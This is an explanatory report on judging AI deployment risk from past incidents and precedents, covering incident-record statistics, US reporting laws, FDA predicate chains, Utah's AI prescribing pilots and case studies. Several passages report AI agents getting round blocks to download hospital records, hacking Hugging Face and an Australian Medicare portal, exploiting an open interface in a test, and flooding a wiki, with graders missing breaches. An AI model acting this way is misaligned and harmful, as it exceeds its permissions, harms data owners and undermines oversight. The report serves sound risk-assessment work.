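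### How much an empty search can prove

An assessor who finds no recorded harm can calculate how high the harm rate might still be, provided she knows how many comparable deployments there have been. Suppose there have been N, and each has the same probability p of causing harm. If the harms are independent and the library records them all, the probability that the library contains none is:

(1 − p)^N

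The 95% upper bound on the harm rate p is the value at which the probability of finding no harm in N deployments falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the assessor would have had a better than 95% chance of finding at least one harm. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/N when N is large. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 10,000 deployments and no harm, the bound is about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%.

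Now suppose the library records only a fraction r of harms. Each deployment then has a probability of p × r of producing a recorded harm, so the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (N × r)

| Share of harms recorded | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful deployments at that rate, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 3 |
| 50% | 0.06% | 6 |
| 10% | 0.3% | 30 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 150 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 3,000 |

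The same empty search is therefore consistent with three harmful deployments or with 150, depending on whether the library records every harm or 2% of them. With fewer deployments, it may not rule out any number of harmful ones. If there had been only 100 deployments and the library recorded 2% of harms, the assessor would have a 13% chance of finding no record even if every deployment had caused harm.

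The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The assessor knows how many comparable deployments there were.
- They all had the same chance of causing harm, and the new deployment has that chance too.
- Harm in one deployment does not make harm in another more likely.
- Every harm had the same known chance of reaching the library, and has had enough time to do so.

The third assumption often fails for AI deployments because many customers use the same product. Suppose the 10,000 deployments are in schools that use only 20 AI tutors between them, and each tutor harms pupils at every school that uses it or at none. An assessor judging a twenty-first tutor then has 20 observations instead of 10,000, and the upper bound is about 14% even if the library records every harm.

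The second assumption is weak if the maths tutor has a memory and most of the earlier ones did not. Choosing which deployments to count is also hard.

The recording rate is also difficult to estimate. Comparing two databases can help if they are independent, because a small overlap then suggests that both are missing many harms. But Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and a similar one run by the OECD draw on largely the same sources. A harm that no newspaper covered would probably be missing from both, so the overlap would make the record look more complete than it is.

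A better approach is to look directly for harm in a smaller number of deployments. If the assessor investigated 300 of the 10,000 schools, chosen at random, thoroughly enough to detect any harm, and found none, the upper bound would be 1%. Searching a library that covers all 10,000 schools but records 2% of harms gives a higher bound of 1.5%. Mengesha and colleagues also recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems when a harm is too private or diffuse for people to report. For the maths tutor, the assessor would ask pupils who had used an earlier tutor with memory what they told it and who found out.

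### How fast the record changes

A search that finds no cases also goes out of date. Tang and colleagues had 346 incidents in the RiskLens library up to October 2024 and added another 1,688 by June 2026. A search in October 2024 would have covered about a sixth of the later collection.

The rate of new entries rose from about 19 a month to about 84. Wider use of AI, greater press interest or more thorough collection could each have contributed, so the rise doesn't show that harm increased fourfold. The AI Incident Database grew much more slowly over a roughly similar period, from 962 incidents in March 2025 to 1,460 when Mengesha and colleagues counted them in 2026.

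The products also changed. Autonomous agents rose from 1% to 18% of the products that Tang and colleagues collected, while software that follows fixed rules fell from 24.7% to 4.0%. New kinds of product have had the least time to cause harm that somebody notices and reports, so they will have the fewest recorded incidents when assessors know least about them. If the maths tutor's maker later lets it email parents or rearrange a pupil's timetable on its own, a search of incidents from before October 2024 will offer little reassurance.

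### Reporting duties in California and New York

Laws that require companies to report incidents could make the record less dependent on the press. One such law, California's SB 53, came into force in January 2026. Another, New York's RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Both apply to developers of "frontier models", which the laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which contains the text of the Californian law, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* show how the reporting duties compare.

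| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after establishing, or having good reason to believe, that it occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Public access to individual reports | No | No |
| Anonymised summary | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 |

Developers have to report only a "critical safety incident". In California this covers four kinds of event:

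1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or suffers an injury.
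4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

An intrusion that injures nobody and does less than catastrophic damage can qualify only under the fourth heading. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hacking that OpenAI's models carried out in the summer of 2026. The targets included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law.

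The laws would do little to help someone assess the maths tutor. A company that builds the tutor on another company's model is not a frontier developer, and a leak of something told in confidence is not a critical safety incident. Neither is a wrongful arrest or an unfair refusal of credit, even if it happens to thousands of people. The laws may eventually provide a less biased count of the most serious events, because developers must report them even if the press does not cover them. But an anonymised yearly total leaves out what each system was doing and why it failed, so an assessor cannot compare those incidents with a new product.

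The EU's AI Act covers more ordinary products, because its reporting duties apply to providers and deployers of high-risk systems. If regulators classified the maths tutor as high-risk, a serious incident would have to be reported to a national authority. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act does not require anyone to combine or publish these reports, and that its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

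### What developers disclose about their own agents

Developers can also publish incidents voluntarily. OpenAI set up a disclosures page after the Hugging Face hack, and by 16 October 2026 it listed 19 cases in which the company's AI agents had misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which an agent tried to get hospital data from a government website. The site blocked its request, but the agent got round the block and downloaded 24 years of records. The agent's written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical. Another AI model grading the agent's work did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem.

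These reports give an assessor better evidence about causes than press coverage does, because OpenAI can read an agent's reasoning and trace its actions step by step. Some of the cases happened during testing and might never have become public without the reports. An assessor of a quite different agent could learn from the hospital case that blocking one route may not stop a persistent agent, and that an automated grader may miss the breach.

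But OpenAI can publish only the incidents it notices. Most of the 19 incidents occurred in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. It has since extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and to all training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at a task. If the page lists more incidents next year, better detection could be the reason. A developer that monitors its agents less closely could publish a shorter list and look safer.

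OpenAI also decides what to publish. In September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover such events.

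Even a complete list of this kind would leave out most of the people AI harms, because it covers only one developer's models, and only cases in which a model failed to follow instructions or did something its developer had not authorised and would not have wanted. If the maths tutor stored what a pupil told it in confidence, as its maker intended, and a teacher then repeated it, the incident would not belong on the list because the model would not have misbehaved.

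## Chains of comparison and approval by resemblance

Reviewers seldom compare a new product with the first of its kind. They compare it with a recent product, which reviewers approved because it resembled an older one. Even if every comparison is careful and every difference is small, the newest product can have little in common with the one reviewers originally examined.

### Why likeness does not carry along a chain

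Suppose ten features of a maths tutor matter for safety, and its maker changes one of them in each new version. The first version is a simple exercise program for use in class.

| Version | What changes | Features shared with the previous version | Features shared with version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The tutor writes its own explanations instead of showing a teacher's | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | Pupils type freely instead of choosing from set answers | 9 | 8 |
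| 4 | Pupils use it alone at home instead of in class | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | It chats in a friendly voice instead of showing plain prompts | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | It remembers past conversations | 9 | 5 |

A reviewer who compares each version with the previous one finds a 90% match every time, even though version 6 shares only half its features with version 1.

If A is identical to B and B is identical to C, then A is identical to C. Similarity doesn't work this way. If d is the number of features on which two products differ, all that follows is:

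d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

If each step changes one feature, the first and last versions in a chain of n steps can differ on up to n features. They differ on fewer if a later step undoes an earlier change.

Small changes can also be riskier in combination. Memory would have done little harm in version 1, because it could have stored only a pupil's answers to sums. In version 6, the pupil can type whatever she likes, no adult is present, the tutor replies warmly, and it stores what she writes. A reviewer who asks only what has changed since version 5 may never consider those four features together.

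Unlike similarity, "at least as safe as" is transitive, so if every version is at least as safe as its predecessor, the last is at least as safe as the first. But tests can't show exact equality, so reviewers allow a margin. If each version's error rate may exceed its predecessor's by up to one percentage point, a tutor that starts with 5% wrong answers could reach 15% after ten approvals. Comparing every version with the first as well as with its predecessor would prevent this, but it helps only if somebody has established that the first was safe.

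### Substantial equivalence

The best documented system of clearance from precedent is the 510(k) route for medical devices in the United States. A manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is *substantially equivalent* to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. Once cleared, the new device can serve as a predicate itself. Most high-risk devices instead need premarket approval, which requires evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective.

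*Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an Institute of Medicine committee's review of the route at the FDA's request, questioned its foundations. All the chains go back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress created the route, and nobody had systematically assessed those devices individually. Clearance therefore establishes only that a device is as safe and effective as its predicate, which may not be very safe or effective. According to the review, Congress intended the route as a temporary measure while the FDA sorted existing devices into classes.

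Since 1990, the FDA has had the power to demand clinical evidence when new technology might make a device less safe than its predicate. But the committee found that new technology rarely prevented clearance. About 15% of the submissions for moderate- and high-risk devices that the FDA decided in 2005–2007 involved new technological characteristics, and the agency found 99.5% of these substantially equivalent.

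The committee recommended replacing the route, but the FDA kept it. The committee objected that the route tested a device's resemblance to earlier devices rather than its safety, and that careful administration could not change this. It did not conclude that cleared devices were generally dangerous, and it accepted that decades of use gave some confidence in the old ones.

### The ancestry of a hip implant

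In a total hip replacement, a ball fixed to the thigh bone turns inside a cup fixed to the pelvis. In 2005 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, in which both surfaces were metal. DePuy had not run a clinical trial of it. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the implant's predicates, the predicates of those predicates, and so on. In a 2013 article, they reported a family tree of 95 devices going back more than five decades. The oldest included metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned in favour of hips with a plastic lining.

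The ASR XL combined a shallow cup with a large metal ball. Earlier devices offered precedents for its parts but not for the combination. In some patients the metal surfaces shed particles of cobalt and chromium that damaged the surrounding tissue. The joint registry for England and Wales found that about 13% of patients with an ASR XL needed another operation within five years. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide.

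*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* attributes such failures partly to *predicate creep*, in which the FDA repeatedly clears devices that differ slightly from their predicates, for example in material or power source, or that treat a different part of the body. It gives another example in surgical mesh, which surgeons have used to support tissue in hernias and later in other sites, including the pelvis.

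*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two were on sale before 1976, including Mersilene, which had 183 descendants. For six others, the FDA's public database had no summary of the evidence, although the law requires one. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without giving the results and contained no clinical data. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but outsiders cannot check the early links of these chains. In *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, Pai (2021) makes a similar complaint about devices in general and calls the practice "daisy-chaining".

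### Recalled predicates and the case for the route

Two studies published in 2023 examined whether devices are more likely to have problems if their predicates did. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues started with 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Devices with such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices without one. Alexander Everhart and colleagues used software to extract the predicates of about 35,000 devices from public documents, and also found more recalls among devices whose predicates had had problems.

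These studies can't show that the new devices inherited a flaw. A fault in a ventilator or an infusion pump can kill, so such products will have more serious recalls than wheelchairs, whatever predicates their makers choose. But a recall at least gives reviewers a reason to look for the same fault in the new device. Unlike an overruled court decision, a recalled device can still legally serve as a predicate unless the FDA itself removed it from the market or a court found that it broke the rules.

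The main argument for the route is that it saves time and money. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA's standard fee was $24,335 for a 510(k) submission and $540,783 for premarket approval, and trials can cost far more than either. Testing every new syringe size in a clinical trial would delay useful products, and doctors would learn almost nothing from the results.

Defenders also point out that manufacturers recall few cleared devices. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 197 of 3,194 such devices (6.2%), and Class I recalls for only 11 (0.3%).

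Critics have cited a study by Zuckerman and colleagues of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that 80 of them (71%) involved devices cleared through 510(k). But according to the same review, the FDA evaluated about 13,500 submissions through 510(k) from 2003 to 2007 and only 217 original applications for premarket approval. The 510(k) route therefore accounted for about 98% of these applications but only 71% of the serious recalls. The periods don't quite match, so the comparison is rough.

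A larger study, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), supports the same conclusion. It reviewed 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017. Cleared devices made up 97% of those recalled, but a device with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of a recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. Premarket approval is for the devices most likely to injure people, and the Institute of Medicine notes that they also face more controls after launch, which makes faults easier to notice. The higher hazards therefore do not mean that clinical trials make devices more dangerous.

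Recall figures miss unnoticed faults, and they count every device equally, so the ASR XL has the same weight as a product that a dozen patients used. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought the data available after launch were too weak to show whether cleared devices were safe. The low recall rates are good support for using the route when a familiar device changes slightly and many doctors are watching the result, but much less so when a device is several links away from any tested device.

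### AI-enabled devices

Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the United States reached the market through 510(k). By mid-2025 the FDA's public list of these devices had more than 1,200 entries, mostly software for reading medical images.

One chain began in February 2018 with ContaCT, Viz.ai's software for flagging suspected strokes on brain scans so that a specialist sees them sooner. It had no suitable predicate, so it went through De Novo review, a separate route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Six months later the FDA cleared Aidoc's software for flagging bleeding in the brain, with ContaCT as the predicate. Both products alert a specialist, but they look for different signs on different kinds of scan. The clearance did not depend on resemblance alone, because Aidoc also had to test how accurately its software found bleeding.

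In a 2023 paper, Urs Muehlematter, Christian Bluethgen and Kerstin Vokinger traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the devices had a direct predicate that did not use AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates. A predicate without AI may be a reasonable guide to how doctors use a measurement, but it can't show how a trained model will fail on patients unlike those in its training data.

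Branden Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation. The researchers did not examine whether the choice of predicate affected recalls.

AI software also changes after clearance. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future updates, so the manufacturer does not have to make a new submission for each one. If another manufacturer later uses that device as a predicate, it has to compare its product with the version from before those updates. This rule keeps changes that the FDA has not individually reviewed out of later chains of comparison.

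### Analogy in AI safety cases

Some AI developers now write *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes analogy among the forms of reasoning a safety case can use. In the paper's example, System X is a new diagnostic tool with the same model architecture and data checks as System Y, which hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the developer infers that System X is safe.

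This argument is better than the arguments behind many clearances, because it has only one declared difference and a record of use. But the harm may arise from the interface. If System Y let doctors examine a scan before it gave an opinion, and System X gives its opinion first, doctors may accept more of System X's mistakes. Two models with the same architecture can also learn different things, and so behave differently, if their developers trained them on different patients. And the record of use is evidence of safety only if somebody looked for missed diagnoses.

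Lee and colleagues warn that analogies "degrade as systems diverge in architecture or context", and consider them most useful before a developer has enough direct evidence. Systems X and Y can diverge even if the hospital changes nothing, because many AI applications run on another company's model, which may change without notice. The two systems could match in January and differ by June.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and often found claims that a system was no worse than some baseline, with no account of whether the baseline itself was safe. The same gap existed with the pre-1976 medical devices. One of their example arguments is that a new language model is acceptable because it does as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. This result shows that the model is no worse on those tests than products many people already use, but not whether those products are safe enough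 for, say, a 13-year-old using an AI maths tutor alone.

They propose that a safety case should name its comparator, set a threshold and list the changes that would require a new assessment. For the maths tutor, the maker might promise to repeat its tests whenever the underlying model changes, and to compare the results with fixed limits as well as with last year's version. Somebody would still have to monitor the tutor in use. At most 10% of the studies linked their safety claims to monitoring after deployment.

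### From renewing prescriptions to issuing them in Utah

Utah's AI office can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. An agreement that began in October 2025 lets an AI system from Doctronic renew clinicians' prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system assesses photographs of an adult's face and issues a first prescription for acne.

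The state's public explanation contrasts the new prescriptions with the renewals rather than using the renewals as a precedent, though they look like an obvious one. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that starting a treatment carries "higher clinical responsibility" and so requires closer scrutiny and strict limits. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's chief medical adviser cited more than 10,000 test cases. The company also told ASCO AI in Oncology, for *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its system's recommendations. None of these accounts gives the results of the renewals as a reason for approving Nolla, though the earlier pilot may still have made officials more comfortable with the idea.

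Those results would have been weak support. About three months after the launch, the state reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that it knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended in the first five months, or 97% if a second physician's approval also counted. The physicians worked for Doctronic and relied on information that the AI had gathered. A physician had to authorise every renewal, so the pilot had not yet tested what happens when the AI acts alone.

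The renewals also depend on a clinician having already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board called for the suspension of Doctronic's pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* reports that state officials defended the pilot partly by saying the AI was "strictly prohibited" from starting new prescriptions. Nolla's pilot removes that safeguard by letting its AI start new prescriptions, but it is more cautious in other respects. The AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it must turn away children, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

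The staged checks supply evidence about the new system itself. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, a physician approves every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them daily. Later reviews cover a weekly sample. In the state's own account, two physicians must approve each early prescription, and the final checks are monthly audits of at least 10%. To leave the first stage, the AI must reach 95% agreement with physicians and never miss a "hard stop", a rule that forces it to hand a patient over to a person.

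Even a perfect start would leave some uncertainty. If the first 100 prescriptions contained no serious error, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 3%. After 600 prescriptions with no serious error, it would be 0.5%. An error that affects one patient in 2,000 would have about a 74% chance of not appearing among those 600. These figures assume that physicians catch every error, but a physician who looks at the same photographs as the AI may miss the same thing.

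The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set higher thresholds for another renewal pilot, run by Legion Health, requiring more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. It may have demanded less agreement for new prescriptions because doctors can reasonably choose different creams for the same mild acne, whereas a renewal is either appropriate or not.

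The state has also changed Doctronic's agreement in a way that limits inference by resemblance. Originally, the AI could move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines has to reach 250 separately, so a good record with one group no longer qualifies the AI for lighter supervision with another.

Nolla may soon test how far the state will apply that principle. Its chief medical adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. The company is also exploring birth control. Each new use could look like a small step from the last, even though a urinary infection, unlike acne, does not show in a photograph of the face and can spread to the kidneys if untreated. If the state allows such uses, it could again require physicians to approve every prescription at the start of each one, however well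 the AI has done with acne.

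## Deployments with no close precedent

When Utah's officials considered Nolla's first prescriptions, they could compare them with an earlier pilot of renewals. Other assessors have no precedent that close, or believe they have none. If the deployment then harms somebody, critics usually point to an older case that they say should have served as a warning. Studying recent harms can help show whether such a warning existed, whether anyone could have found it beforehand, and whether anyone acted on it.

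### A search rule fixed in advance

People who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People he had told that a particular outcome occurred gave it a higher probability, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) similarly argue in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* that AI harms nobody has observed before are hard to foresee, even if they later look obvious.

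Someone searching for old cases after the event also knows what to type. She can search for "agent hacks government website", whereas the people who launched the agent thought of it as a research assistant. A rule fixed before the search removes some of this advantage:

1. Describe the product only as its maker could have described it on the day before launch.
2. Count only cases that were public by then.
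3. Call a case a surface match if it involved the same type of product and users, and a structural match if the same steps led to harm. A case can be both.
4. Count the maker as having acted on a case only if it changed the product, or the controls on it, in a way that addressed the harm.

The three tests below apply this rule to notorious deployments, using well-known news reports and company documents instead of a full database search. They can show that a matching case existed, but they can't prove that none did or show how many false alarms the same search would have produced.

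### Image tools that undress real people

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI let users of the social network X ask its chatbot, Grok, to edit pictures posted there. Many took ordinary photographs that women had posted and asked Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature in January 2026, and an EU ban on AI "nudification" apps has applied since 2 December 2026.

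Before launch, xAI could have described the feature as a tool that edits photographs of people on request. A search for such tools would have found DeepNude, an app from June 2019 that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its maker withdrew it within days. In 2020 the security company Sensity reported that a Telegram bot had done the same to more than 100,000 women. By 2023 schools in Spain and the United States were dealing with pupils who had made such images of classmates. These cases match Grok's feature both on the surface and in structure, since each let a stranger or classmate sexualise a photograph of a woman or girl without her consent.

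In May 2025 the news site 404 Media had also reported that Grok itself, when asked to remove a woman's clothes, would show her in underwear or a bikini. Outsiders can't tell which reports xAI's staff discussed before the December launch, but the staff almost certainly knew about the problem. Any safeguards they added did not stop an obvious kind of request.

Other developers did act on such warnings. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, it initially barred users from uploading and editing realistic faces, partly because of the risk of deepfakes. DeepNude's maker had reassured himself with a different comparison, telling the news site Motherboard that people could already do the same thing in Photoshop. He treated Photoshop as a precedent that cleared his app, but ignored the fact that faking a nude in Photoshop took skill and time, while his app took seconds.

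### Companion chatbots and minors

Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Users talk to invented characters, and the company accepted Americans aged 13 and over. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of the characters. His mother sued the company that October. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

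The record before launch contained parts of this story:

- In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone.
- In 2018 the BBC tested two mental health chatbots and found that neither responded properly when a child reported sexual abuse.
- In 2021 Marita Skjuve and colleagues published interviews with 18 users of the companion chatbot Replika, some of whom had become strongly attached to it.

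An assessor could have put these together and worried about a lonely teenager who grows attached to a chatbot and tells it that he is in danger. But no widely reported case involved a child being harmed by this combination.

Closer precedents appeared within months of Character.AI's launch. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In March a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had talked for six weeks to a chatbot on the app Chai. Both products closely resembled Character.AI's, and both cases became public about a year before Setzer died. An assessor who searched only at launch would have missed them.

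Character.AI's founders also knew of a precedent that was not in any public collection of cases. They had built a chatbot at Google, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had refused to release it because it did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards. That decision could not bind the founders after they left Google.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had asked one of their agents to look into public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in Australia's parliament to reconstruct what followed on 19 June. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency, then turned to a website that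 publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

There it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes "a new kind of cyber incident". A search for earlier cases involving agents that research public spending would therefore have found nothing obviously similar, though it might have found research tools that produced fake references.

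OpenAI's own safety report on its o1 model, published in September 2024, describes a case with the same structure. In a hacking exercise, the software that the model was supposed to attack failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that somebody had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer. In both cases, the model's first route failed, somebody else's mistake had left another one open, and no control stopped the model from taking it.

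A reviewer could have argued that the earlier case did not apply because the exercise had asked the model to hack, while the agent had only a research question. That argument would have sounded reasonable in early June.

OpenAI knew about the o1 case because it had published it. But the agent still had access to outside websites. The company discovered the breach only through a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which had recorded it by 12 August. The published documents do not show whether the people who set up the agent had considered the o1 case.

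### Three ways to miss a warning

An assessor can miss a warning because no precedent existed, because one existed but nobody found it, or because somebody knew of it and ignored it. The three deployments fit these categories roughly as follows.

| Deployment | Closest earlier cases | Match | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | DeepNude; reports about Grok itself | Surface and structure | Known but ignored |
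| Character.AI at launch, September 2022 | ELIZA; the BBC's tests; Replika's users | Partial | No complete case existed |
| Character.AI from spring 2023 | Italy's order; the death in Belgium | Surface and structure | Known but ignored, or not found |
| OpenAI's research agent, June 2026 | The o1 hacking exercise | Structure only | Not found by the team, or known but ignored |

Better search tools help only when a case exists but nobody has found it, and none of the rows is a clear example of that. Their absence is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because journalists and lawyers look for ignored warnings, and notorious harms may therefore involve more of them than ordinary harms do.

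Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company failed to find a case or found it and ignored it. If reviewers had to list the cases they found and explain why each did not apply, later investigators could see which had happened. Having to write down a poor reason might also make some reviewers reconsider.

Commercial pressure can make even a familiar warning easy to ignore. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a bot that the owner of the technology site Gizmodo used to write and publish entertainment articles without human review. Similar products had already failed at other news organisations, and Gizmodo's bot then made factual errors in several articles, including a chronological list of Star Wars films. A larger case library would not have helped, because the publisher was in the news business and had every opportunity to hear about its competitors' mistakes.

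Sometimes an event has happened but nobody has written it up as a case yet. The Medicare breach was in OpenAI's logs from June, but the company did not email the Australian government until 10 September. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reported the first disclosures under the company's new framework a week later. Another developer preparing a similar agent in July could have searched every public case library and found nothing about the breach.

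If there is no precedent, the assessor has to imagine the harm. Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 papers accepted for a major AI conference in 2020, which had asked researchers to discuss how their work might cause harm. Some authors considered only mass disasters or harm to companies, and others blamed any harm on future users. One paper concluded that a failure of its method would confuse researchers or engineers but not harm society. Boyarskaya and colleagues warn that general checklists can also narrow what people imagine.

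Waiting for a case to appear also has a drawback. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote the technology scholar David Collingridge, who observed in the early 1980s that nobody can foresee a technology's harms while it is still easy to change, and that changing it has become expensive by the time everybody can see them.

### The reference class problem

An assessor without a close precedent may still be able to place the product in a broader group and ask how often members of that group cause harm. But every product belongs to many groups, and different groups can lead to different forecasts, which is known as the *reference class problem*. The Victorian logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance*. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, which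 lead to opposite forecasts for him.

The AI maths tutor is both tutoring software and a chatbot that remembers its users. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 tutoring products (2%) and 30 of 100 chatbots with memory (30%) have caused harm, and that ten products belong to both groups. Even with these exact figures, we would know almost nothing about those ten. None of them might have caused harm, or all of them might have, which would leave 10 harmful products among the other 990 tutors and 20 among the other 90 chatbots. Averaging 2% and 30% would not give a reliable estimate, because the harm may depend on the combination of tutoring and memory.

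The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but narrower classes contain fewer cases. If the assessor counted only the ten tutors with memory and found that none had harmed anyone, the upper bound on the harm rate would be about 26%, even with complete records. For the Medicare agent, the narrowest useful class was research agents with open internet access and no normal safeguards. That class probably had few members outside the AI companies, and outsiders could not count them.

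### The outside view and its critics

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo made the best-known case for using a reference class even when there is no close precedent. They distinguished an *inside view*, in which people forecast from the details of their own project, from an *outside view*, in which they start from what happened to similar projects.

Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school curriculum on decision making. Its members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. He asked a curriculum expert on the team how long comparable groups had taken. The expert, whose own estimate had been in the same range, recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and the team ended up taking eight years.

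People can usually think of a plausible route to success but don't notice how many small things could go wrong. The outside view allows for these problems without anyone having to name them. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported that rail projects had cost about 45% more than planned on average, so a planner can add a margin to a rail budget before knowing what will cause the overrun.

An AI assessor can apply the same idea to her own organisation. Suppose 6 of the last 40 products her company approved caused a harm that the reviewers had not listed. She might then start from a 15% chance that the maths tutor will also cause some unlisted harm. Her reference class is the company's past reviews rather than similar products, so she can use it even when the product is new. However, she can only calculate this rate if someone followed up on those 40 approvals.

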